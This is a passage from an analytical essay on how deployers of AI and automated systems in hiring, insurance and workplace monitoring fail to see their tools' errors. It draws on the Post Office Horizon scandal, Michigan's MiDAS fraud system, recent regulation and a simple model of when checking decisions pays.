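Some errors have nothing to do with demographic groups. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias from names. But when a model compared two résumés, its choice depended significantly on which one came first. An applicant could lose an interview because of the order of the résumés, and comparing results for men and women, or for Black and White applicants, would not reveal the error.

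Models also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this on 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Several models each wrote a new summary for the top of each résumé, then chose between their own summary and the original. After adjustment for measurable differences in writing quality, the larger models chose their own about 84 to 91 times out of 100, which is 67 to 82 percentage points more often than they chose the original. They sometimes preferred their own even when human readers thought the original was better.

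Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in which five human-written and five AI-written résumés competed for four interviews. Applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, and human-written résumés did worst in business fields such as sales and accounting. Carol, who wrote her own résumé for a payroll job, would have been at a disadvantage even if the software had read her dates correctly. The models tested are from the GPT-4o generation. Simple remedies narrowed GPT-4o's gap of 82 points. Telling it to ignore who had written the text reduced the gap to 61, and letting two smaller models vote alongside it reduced the gap to 30. But an employer will use these remedies only if it knows about the problem.

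All of these audits tested general-purpose models in artificial conditions, so they do not measure the error rate of any product an employer might buy. They do show that the error rate depends on the model, the task and even the order of the résumés. A deployer therefore needs evidence about its own tool, but the evidence it collects in everyday use has a large gap.

### The suitable applicants an employer never sees

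Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them are suitable. A screening tool advances 100 people, 70 of whom are suitable.

| | Advanced | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Unsuitable | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The employer meets the 100 people the tool advanced and finds that 70% of them are suitable. Choosing at random would have given 20%, so the tool is clearly useful. But it also rejected 130 suitable people, nearly two-thirds of all the suitable applicants. The employer cannot work this out, because it never learns how the 900 rejected applicants would have done. Learning outcomes only for the people a system accepts is called selective feedback.

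The 70% figure alone doesn't show how many suitable people the tool missed. If only 70 of the 1,000 applicants had been suitable, the same figure would mean that the tool had found them all.

If an employer has room for only 100 people, the tool's errors account for only 30 of the 130 rejections. The employer would have had to turn away 100 suitable applicants even with a perfect tool, and another 30 missed out because the tool gave 30 places to unsuitable people. But an employer that could easily have interviewed 250 people has lost far more suitable applicants than it realises.

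An employer's success rate could stay at 70% even if its tool excluded a whole group. Suppose the tool misreads every CV with two columns, as the garden-centre chain's software misread Carol's, and rejects all 200 people who used that layout, 40 of whom are suitable. If it still finds 70 suitable people among the other 800 applicants, the rate is still 70%. Formal bias audits compare groups such as men and women, and could reveal that a tool was excluding one of them, but hardly anyone counts rejections by page layout.

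Even counts by demographic group can mislead if they are too broad. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a public employment service's partly automated system, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Outcomes looked equal overall, but the audit found disparities at particular salary levels and ages and for some combinations of characteristics.

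### More experience, the same gap

Using the tool for longer does not show the employer how many suitable people it rejects. After ten similar rounds of hiring, the employer has met 1,000 people whom the tool advanced, and 700 of them were suitable. The margin of error on the tool's success rate has shrunk from about 9 percentage points to about 3, so managers can rightly feel surer of the 70%. In those rounds the tool has also rejected 1,300 suitable people, and the employer has met none of them. The employer's records would look the same if the number were 50 or 3,000. If the vendor retrains the tool on the employer's hires, the training data will still contain no information about the kinds of people the old version rejected.

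The errors that an employer can see may even lead to more hidden ones. Everyone in the office can see a bad hire, and a manager who has just dealt with one may ask for a stricter setting. That could let fewer unsuitable people through but reject more suitable ones. The success rate would rise, and the managers would conclude that the change had worked.

An employer can test the rejections by advancing some rejected applicants at random. If it invites 90 of the 900, it should find about 13 suitable, which suggests about 130 among all 900. With a sample this small, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 65 to 195. But even if the true number were 65, the employer would be turning away almost as many suitable people as it advanced. Someone who read the 90 CVs closely might also notice that the software had misread the dates on those with two columns.

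The rejected applicants to be interviewed have to be chosen at random, because a recruiter who picked the most promising ones would overestimate how often the tool rejects suitable people. It also helps if the interviewers don't know which applicants the tool rejected, since they might mark them down. An interview is still an imperfect test. If only the job itself shows who is suitable, the employer would have to hire some of the applicants the tool rejected, which few managers would agree to.

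Random assignment made the two groups of applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment alike at the start. One group produced more lasting hires, so the other must have contained suitable people whom the recruiters had missed. The recruiters had not discovered this in their ordinary work. But the experiment cannot show how many suitable applicants were missed in both groups, because nobody hired the other 90% of applicants.

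Premise 2 therefore depends on what the deployer is confident about. An employer may have years of evidence that its shortlists are good, but it has almost no evidence that it rejects few suitable people unless it has run a test like the one above. The doubts of Greenhouse's recruiters suggest that some people in deploying organisations understand this. Surveys have not asked executives to rate the two beliefs separately, so it is unknown how many confuse them. They would be easy to confuse, because a good shortlist looks like proof that the tool works.

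### Errors that come back and errors that do not

A rejected applicant rarely goes back to the employer. She usually does not know why it turned her down, and she may have another job within a few weeks.

A person whose insurance claim is wrongly denied has more reason to challenge the decision and more to support her case. She knows what she lost, her policy sets out what the insurer owes her, and she can send in further evidence. Each time the insurer reverses a denial, it learns of a mistake its software made. This feedback is selective too, since the insurer hears only from people who challenge a decision. If it reverses 20 denials in a year, its software may have made 20 mistakes or 2,000. But by studying its reversals, the insurer could at least find out what kinds of claims the software gets wrong.

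The mistakes that stay hidden in insurance are partly the opposite of those in hiring. Employers notice when someone they hired does badly, but they don't find out which rejected applicants would have done well. Insurers hear about some of the valid claims they refuse, but people whose invalid claims are paid seldom complain.

A chatbot's mistakes may come to light or stay hidden. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a refund may ring up angrily a week later, when the money has not arrived. If she believes the answer, the company may count the conversation as a success.

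### What vendors know and buyers do not

A deployer that cannot see its tool's mistakes depends heavily on what the vendor tells it. The vendor knows, or could find out, what data the tool was trained on and how it performed in tests. Castleman and colleagues argue that without minimum standards or open test data, customers "cannot meaningfully assess a tool's reliability". Vendors also have an incentive to publish their best results. "AI vendors love flashy numbers," Jabarian said in Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*.

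A vendor's figure can be true and still mislead. Suppose a vendor reports that its scores correctly predicted the performance of 90% of the people its customers hired. The customers only know how the people they hired performed, so the figure leaves out everyone they rejected. Adding records from another hundred customers would make the figure look more impressive, but it would still leave out the rejected applicants.

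Economists call a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad a "market for lemons", after the slang for a faulty used car. Buyers will pay only what an average product is worth. If that is less than a good product costs to make, sellers of good products leave and average quality falls further. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose AI systems in such a market, although it kept the price fixed and studied only the buyers.

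In an online experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for every correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. The lemons with high labels were like a product that does well in the vendor's tests and badly on a customer's own cases.

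Participants who saw only names learned little, although they found out after every decision whether it had been right. They used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. The accuracy label did not change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. It added about 1.2 correct answers in every ten decisions when there were three lemons and 0.8 when there were six. With nine lemons it made no reliable difference, because only one of the four systems with the high label was good, so someone who trusted the label would still usually pick a lemon. With three lemons, seven of the eight systems with the high label were good.

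An employer's trust in a vendor's accuracy figure should therefore depend on how many bad products are on the market, which no one has measured for hiring software. If most tools are good, cautious employers may be missing their benefits, as PSG's recruiters would have if the decision had been theirs. Full information did not make people's trust accurate either. Another group could identify the one good system among nine bad ones with certainty, but still let it make only 57.7% of their decisions.

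Real employers can ask a vendor for references, run a trial and stay with one product for years, whereas these participants faced a new set of systems at every decision. But the participants learned the right answer every time and still misjudged the market. Employers get that kind of feedback about the people they hire, but almost never about the people they turn away.

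## Workplace monitoring and belief in the system's record over the worker's account

Employers can get feedback on monitoring software that they can't get on hiring software, as long as managers are willing to believe their employees. An employee whom the software has marked as idle usually still works there and can tell her manager that it was wrong, whereas an employer never learns how the applicants its hiring software rejected would have done in the job.

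### From a log to a dismissal

Suppose that Carol, still in her old payroll job, works from home on a laptop that logs her typing and mouse movements. The software counts any five minutes without either as idle and the rest as active, with a target of 80% active time. In the last week of the tax year, Carol spends hours on the phone to colleagues about their tax codes. Her active time falls to 61%, and her manager gets an alert. Under company policy, a second alert within three months means a written warning and the loss of a £150 bonus, and a third can mean dismissal.

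Carol could mention the phone calls at several points. If the software lets her label idle periods, her explanation goes into the record before anyone sees a score. If her manager asks about the alert before acting on it, she has to convince only him, and he has not yet made up his mind. Once he has issued the warning, she needs him to admit a mistake or someone senior to overrule him.

Some companies leave managers out of the decision. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the Dutch regulator's conclusions about Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers had no income from Uber while suspended. The regulator fined Uber almost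 €825 million in August 2026. Uber has appealed, and a spokesperson quoted in Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* said that its policies include human reviews.

A survey of platform workers in Texas gives some idea of how often such suspensions are wrong. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger protection of these workers, ran the survey, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the high rate of reversals suggests that the companies cut off many people's income before finding out what had happened.

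Such software is common in ordinary workplaces too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the term "algorithmic management" for software that fully or partly automates managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in Europe, Japan and the United States. According to the OECD's report, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern about them, and over a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable if a tool's decision was wrong. A manager with that worry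 may find it safer to follow the tool than to overrule it, because nobody can then blame him for trusting an employee who turns out to be lying.

### The argument for believing the record

Employers have a reasonable argument for trusting the record over the worker's account. Software logs events as they happen and applies the same rule to everybody, whereas workers explain themselves later, from memory, when their pay or jobs are at stake. Managers also tend to believe the people they like, and an employer that relies on the record at least avoids favouring charming employees over quiet ones.

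Some people lie when they gain from it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites a large review of laboratory experiments in which roughly half the participants cheated. In other experiments it cites, between 40% and 70% of participants were completely honest although lying would have earned them more. A manager who disbelieves every excuse is therefore wrong about many people, but some scepticism is reasonable.

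The weaker part of the argument is the inference that a consistent record is a correct one. Carol's software measures typing accurately and consistently, but it will underrate her whenever her job involves talking. Its mistakes fall on the same person each March, whereas a careless supervisor's might even out over a year.

An accurate record can also leave out the reason for what it shows. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in which a Bologna court found that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders. Its system reduced their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The riders had been absent, so checking the attendance log more carefully would not have helped them.

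A manager can easily underestimate how many of a monitoring system's flags are wrong. Suppose a delivery firm's van cameras record 1,000 shifts, and drivers use a phone at the wheel in 20 of them. The cameras correctly flag 18 of those 20 shifts and wrongly flag 5% of the other 980. The manager then sees 67 flags, of which 49 are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver used a phone | 18 | 2 | 20 |
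| Driver did not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Although the cameras are right about 95% of the shifts, 73% of their flags are wrong. If all 49 of the innocent drivers they flagged deny using a phone, and so do 15 of the 18 guilty ones, then 49 of the 64 denials, or 77%, are true. A manager who sided with the camera every time because "they all say that" would punish 49 innocent people.

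The answer changes if phone use is common. With the same cameras and phone use on 300 of 1,000 shifts, about 89% of the flags would be correct and only 13% of the denials true, so the manager would have good reason to believe the camera. Whether he should defer to the cameras thus depends on how common the misconduct is. He can't learn that from a count of flags, but he could by watching a random sample of clips.

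The argument also overlooks that the company, like the worker, has something to gain. A company that docks pay for idle time saves money on every working minute wrongly recorded as idle, and it chose the five-minute rule and the 80% target. Even without any dishonesty, it will probably learn of errors that lose it money sooner than errors that save it money. It usually holds the logs as well, so an employee who wants to prove the software wrong has to ask the company for the evidence.

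### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office's treatment of the people who ran its branches is the best-documented case of an organisation believing its system's records over workers' accounts. The system, Horizon, was ordinary accounting software with no AI. ICL, later part of the Japanese company Fujitsu, built it, and the Post Office installed it in branches nationwide from 1999, after trials.

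Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who often ran a shop on the same premises. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money and stock the branch should have. At the end of an accounting period, the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall they could not explain.

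Some shortfalls existed only in the software. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording an £8,000 cash transfer. She pressed the key again several times, and Horizon recorded £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Other faults made transactions disappear or appear twice. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

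Helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, followed the helpline's instructions for correcting a shortfall of about £2,000 and watched it double. Subpostmasters with a shortfall could pay it, ask for an investigation that seldom examined the software, or sign accounts stating that the cash was there, which let them open the next morning. Many signed, and the Post Office could then also charge them with false accounting, which was easier to prove than theft. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge that might have sent her to prison.

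The Post Office kept collecting evidence that seemed to confirm Horizon's figures but did not check them independently. When its auditors visited a branch, they counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure, which was the figure in dispute. Subpostmasters who paid a shortfall from their savings seemed to have accepted the debt, and those who pleaded guilty seemed to have confessed, but both groups were under pressure that the Post Office applied because of Horizon's figure.

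In most cases the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. In 2010 it prosecuted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, for stealing about £74,000. She argued that Horizon might be at fault, and her lawyers struggled to obtain its data. Days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a report of a fault affecting branch accounts, but her defence did not receive it. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

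The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996, so the annual rate rose about sevenfold. Either subpostmasters had become much more dishonest just as the software arrived, or the software was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed, or it was producing false shortfalls. The Post Office could have tested the third possibility by checking the accounts of branches where nobody was under suspicion. Even if Horizon recorded nearly every sale correctly, false shortfalls could have been common among the cases investigators saw, because they saw only the branches that did not balance.

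Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in Wales, organised a group of 555 subpostmasters who took the Post Office to the High Court. In 2019 the judge ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust". Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has long campaigned for the victims, says the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

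The Post Office Horizon Inquiry (2025) called the effect on the victims "disastrous", and its chairman thought there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of it. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, he also concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office had known about the system's faults. Deference to the record therefore doesn't fully explain the prosecutions. Many auditors and helpline staff probably believed Horizon, but some of their superiors had reasons to doubt it and went on prosecuting.

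Money may partly explain why the Post Office trusted its system's records over the accounts of the people it prosecuted. While the prosecutions went on, it collected repayments for shortfalls, and admitting a fault would have put every earlier conviction in doubt. For 15 years, its errors seemed to cost it little. The compensation came much later, and the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to the inquiry's first volume, puts the total paid at over £1.2 billion, shared among 9,100 people. The government pays most of this, and the managers who made the errors pay hardly any.

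### A presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for the subpostmasters to dispute computer records. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. Critics thought the rule let guilty people escape on technicalities, and the Post Office was among those who wanted it repealed. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, as the Law Gazette recounts. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

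A defendant may rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly, but a village shopkeeper had no access to Horizon's code, its fault reports or the accounts of other branches. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing on the information security blog Bentham's Gaze, notes that bank customers face the same difficulty when they dispute a payment.

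But the presumption was only one of the obstacles. According to Mayer Brown, Parliament abolished a similar requirement for civil cases in 1995 and put no presumption in its place. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, still lost a civil case in 2007 over a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge held him to the accounts he had signed, so he had to show that they were wrong. The costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. Removing the presumption would therefore not help every worker in his position.

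Reform has been slow. The government asked for views in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption and required prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE, in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), supported stricter rules on admitting computer evidence, partly because AI and faked recordings are likely to spread in criminal cases.

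The presumption was still in force when the Lords debated the subject again on 10 March 2026. Peers discussed a plan to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. One of them welcomed the plan but complained that it left the "absurdity" in place. Ministers were worried about how many ordinary records come from computers. The objection has some merit, because a court could waste days on proof that a phone had recorded the time of a call correctly. Chakrabarti's test might avoid that, since a reasonable demonstration could be very short for a phone log but would have to include the fault reports for a disputed accounting system.

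In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Lord Beamish described Capture, an error-prone accounting program that the Post Office had supplied on floppy disks before Horizon. He said the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal even though the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims. The convicted subpostmaster had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

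Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. This may be harder with AI. An engineer could find the cause of a Horizon error in the code and reproduce the error, but a machine-learning model's fraud score can be wrong about a person even when the program has no fault. The accused person would have to show that the model is unreliable for cases like theirs, which usually requires data about many other people.

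### Michigan's fraud system

A court had to convict people in the Horizon cases, but Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that people had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had filed. One method spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so somebody who had earned all that money before losing the job appeared to have been working while claiming benefits.

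The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer checked. If she did not answer within about ten days, or if the software rated her answers unsatisfactory, it found her guilty. The state demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fully automated findings and reversed 93% of them. Michigan eventually agreed to a $20 million settlement for people whose money it had seized.

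The agency treated a claimant's silence as evidence against her, although most of those who didn't respond may not have seen the message. It deferred to its system even more than the Post Office did, because it had no competing account to disbelieve. The reversals came from a review that the agency began under pressure from lawsuits and federal officials, not from routine monitoring of its own results.

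### What monitoring does to performance and honesty

On average, monitoring does not seem to improve staff performance, though an employer might put up with some wrong flags if it made staff work harder or behave better. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, combined results from 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, which is practically zero. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour such as deliberately working slowly.

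Those last three effects are small. If half of a workforce is monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means that the average monitored employee is more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored employees. Monitoring may also not be the cause, because some of the underlying studies were surveys and an employer may install monitoring when its staff are already unhappy or dishonest. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) covered 94 samples with about 23,000 people and likewise found more stress and no gain in performance. Workers' attitudes were better where the monitoring was more open and less invasive.

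Monitoring can bring large benefits in particular workplaces even when its average effect is near zero. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners had installed software that detects suspicious transactions, such as a waiter cancelling a bill after the customer has paid in cash. Identifiable theft fell by about a fifth, but the larger gain came from sales, which rose by about 7%. The same waiters seem to have put more effort into serving customers once stealing became riskier. Because the restaurants adopted the software at different times, the researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting, which makes the result fairly convincing.

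Cameras in lorries have produced good results too. Hickman and Hanowski (2011) followed two American haulage firms that recorded risky driving and had managers review the clips with the drivers. Risky incidents fell by 38% at one firm and 52% at the other. The study had no separate comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. It also cannot distinguish the effect of the cameras from that of the conversations, in which drivers had a chance to explain what had happened.

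Both successes involved conduct that the system could identify fairly well. A cancelled bill or a hard brake is much closer to what the employer cares about than five minutes without typing. Poor measures can reward cheating. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over claims that they had simulated keyboard activity to look busy. An employee who uses a mouse-jiggling device will score better than Carol on the phone, so an employer that trusts the score will suspect Carol instead.

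Being watched can also stop people from doing useful things that are hard to explain. For *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) hung curtains around some production lines in a Chinese phone factory, and output rose by 10% to 15%. The workers had found quicker methods that broke the official procedure, and they had been hiding them because persuading a manager took longer than following the rules. A log of official steps would have made those workers look worse for using the quicker methods.

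How a system checks people may affect how honest they are with it. Protte and Mir Djawadi had participants roll a die in private and report the number, with more money for higher numbers. A person or a machine might then verify the report, and anyone caught lying paid a substantial penalty. Participants cheated about equally with both when they knew the rules of the check, but by significantly more with a machine when the rules were vague. In that case, fewer people exaggerated slightly, and most either told the truth or claimed the maximum.

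The experiment involved a single decision and no employer, so it provides little evidence about how people behave after months of monitoring. But it bears on the case for deferring to the record, which rests on the assumption that workers' dishonesty is fixed. An employer that keeps its monitoring rules secret to stop people from gaming them may increase the lying it then gives as its reason for believing the record. Protte and Mir Djawadi also cite a study of a ride-hailing company in which drivers under tighter algorithmic control treated customers worse.

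### Laws that make employers listen

Two recent laws limit how far an employer may rely on the record alone. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers the approximately 43 million people who work through apps. Companies must tell them how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and may not process data about their emotional or psychological state. Only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss them. Workers can also contest significant decisions and have a human review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The company must give its reasons in writing and answer a request for review within two weeks.

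Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only four did so in time, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Most of the EU's platform workers therefore still depend on older law.

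The Uber fine shows that the older law has some force. It rests on the EU's general data protection rules, which already restrict fully automated decisions, and any company would find it hard to dismiss as a minor expense. But the fine came six years after the drivers' collective complaint, which the French regulator CNIL dates to 2020 in *Automated decisions* (2026), and the appeal is still to come. A driver who lost her account in 2018 has probably found other work by now.

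California has gone further for ordinary employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing an earlier version that he considered too broad. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the new bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. From 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone solely on the basis of an automated system. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output, and the employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it misleading. The employee is entitled to a notice and a description of her data.

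Like the rule that England abolished in 2000, this requires the party relying on the computer to support its output. But the support may be weak, because an employer can corroborate the output either with other evidence, such as witness interviews, or with the data that the system used to produce it. Carol's manager could open the log, see that she did not type for most of Tuesday afternoon and conclude that the alert was correct, much as the Post Office's auditors checked a branch's cash against Horizon's own figure. He would learn about the phone calls only if he asked her, and the notice telling her whom to contact arrives with the decision to discipline her.

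## When checking AI decisions pays for the deployer

Carol's manager would need perhaps fifteen minutes to phone her and ask about that Tuesday afternoon. If premise 3 is right and errors cost deployers little, her employer may lose money by having him call. Simple arithmetic shows when checking costs more than it saves.

### What a check is worth

Suppose that checking one AI decision costs *c*, mostly in the reviewer's time, and catches an error with probability *m* if there is one. The software gets a fraction *p* of its decisions wrong, and each error costs everyone affected, including the deployer, a total of *L*. On average a check then prevents a loss of *p × m × L*, so it is worthwhile for everyone together when

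*p × m × L > c*

The deployer counts only its own part of the loss, the borne share *s*, and has to use the error rate it believes in. For the deployer, a check pays when

*believed p × m × s × L > c*

Suppose a check costs $12, the software is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and each error costs $2,000. Each check then saves $60 on average, five times its cost. A deployer that bears 10% of the loss saves only $6 per check, so it loses money by checking. If it also believes the software is wrong only 2% of the time, it expects to save only $2.40 per check.

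| Borne share | Value of the $12 check if the deployer knows the error rate is 5% | Value if it believes the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6 | $2.40 |
| 20% | $12 | $4.80 |
| 30% | $18 | $7.20 |
| 50% | $30 | $12 |
| 100% | $60 | $24 |

A deployer that knows the true error rate breaks even on checking when it bears 20% of the losses from errors, but one that believes the rate is 2% would expect to break even only when it bears 50%.

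The effects of overconfidence and cost-shifting multiply. In the example, overconfidence cuts the apparent value of a check to 40% of what it should be, and cost-shifting cuts it to 10%, so together they leave 4%. Removing only one of them may not be enough to make the deployer check. If the deployer learns that its error rate is 5% but its share stays at 10%, the check is worth $6 to it, half of the $12 the check costs. If a new law raises its share to 30% but it still believes the error rate is 2%, the check seems to be worth $7.20. With both changes, the check is worth $18 to the deployer, and it starts checking.

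Better information alone would therefore lead deployers to start checking only if their share is between 20% and 50%. Above 50%, they check even though they are overconfident. Below 20%, a perfectly informed deployer would correctly conclude that checking loses it money. Deployers in this group also have little reason to pay for better information, since knowing the true error rate would not change what they do, so their overconfidence may last longest.

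Error rates vary from case to case, and a deployer can send only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. With the same costs, a check is worthwhile for everyone taken together when the chance of an error is above 1%. A deployer with a 10% share would check only when it is above 10%. If the deployer also underestimated every error rate by the same proportion as before, it would check only when the true chance was above 25%. A company can therefore employ reviewers and still check far too few decisions.

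In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model many firms that deploy AI agents. Each firm bears some fraction of the social cost of unverified work. Whenever that fraction is below one, the firms verify too little, and as it approaches zero they stop verifying. One firm's checking also produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, which gives each firm a further reason to leave the checking to others.

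Overconfidence enters in Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*. They model a professional, such as a doctor, who buys predictions from an algorithm and overestimates its accuracy. After a favourable prediction she can go ahead at once, or first make the effort to work out whether going ahead would bring her any benefit. This effort does not test the prediction itself, but it prevents some harm to others because she sometimes decides not to proceed. She makes the effort only if it costs less than

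*perceived error rate × chance that going ahead earns her nothing × (her share of the harm − her expected gain from going ahead)*

The perceived error rate and her share of the harm multiply here too, but because her expected gain is subtracted, a low share weakens her incentive more. Suppose the harm is $2,000 and she expects to gain $200 by going ahead. If she bears half the harm, the last bracket is $800. If she bears a fifth, it is $200. If she bears a tenth, it is zero, and she has no reason to reconsider.

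### How much of the loss comes back

The borne share is hard to measure, but it is fairly clear what raises and lowers it in each setting.

When the garden-centre chain rejected Carol's job application, it bore £200 of the £4,200 cost, or about 5%. That sum leaves out the gain to the candidate who got the job instead. If the job was worth £3,000 to him, the net loss was £1,200 and the chain's share was about 17%, though Carol's own loss was the same. An employer's share is higher where good applicants are scarce. A hospital with three applicants for a surgeon's post would lose much more by rejecting the best one than a shop with 340 applicants for a clerk's post. Damage to the employer's reputation adds little to its loss, because few rejected applicants know that the software made a mistake. A profit-seeking employer would want its recruiter to skim the red applications, as Carol's recruiter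 did, because bad hires cost the employer more than false rejections.

An insurer that wrongly refuses a $2,000 claim keeps the $2,000. The share of the loss it bears is then negative, meaning it profits from the error, unless something else makes the refusal expensive. A successful appeal doesn't make it expensive enough, because the insurer then pays only what it already owed, plus some administrative costs. Losing customers might, if policyholders hear about refusals and can easily switch, but the insurer may be content to lose a customer with a costly illness. When the software wrongly pays a claim, the insurer loses the full amount, so it has a strong reason to check payments. Without penalties or damages, it has very little reason to check refusals.

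A company whose chatbot wrongly refuses a refund keeps the money, but it can lose future sales because its customers often buy again. If an airline saves $80 this way but loses a passenger who spends $1,000 a year, the error costs the airline more than it costs her. The airline risks this loss only if she realises the answer was wrong and can fly with another airline.

In workplace monitoring, the share depends largely on how easily the employer can replace the worker. If Carol loses her £150 bonus because of a false alert, her employer saves £150, but if she resigns over it, the employer has to find and train another payroll clerk, which could easily cost thousands. A delivery app that wrongly suspends a courier replaces them within minutes.

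Regulators can raise the deployer's share of the cost of errors through fines, but the average fine per error matters more than the size of any one fine. If one error in 500 led to a $100,000 fine, the deployer's cost per error would rise by $200. In the earlier example, this would in effect raise its share from 10% to 20%, where checking breaks even. A fine as large as Uber's could have the same effect even if it were much rarer. But the people who decide how much to check may expect to bear less of the cost than their organisation does. The Post Office's managers, for example, have borne less than the Post Office has.

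Catalini and colleagues' model predicts that firms will pay for expert checking where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and that they will deploy AI without such checking where harm is spread thinly and enforcement is weak. Rejected job applications seem to fit the second case well. In the model, checking also costs more the longer the truth takes to emerge, and an employer may need months to find out whether someone can do a job.

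### The Learned Hand rule

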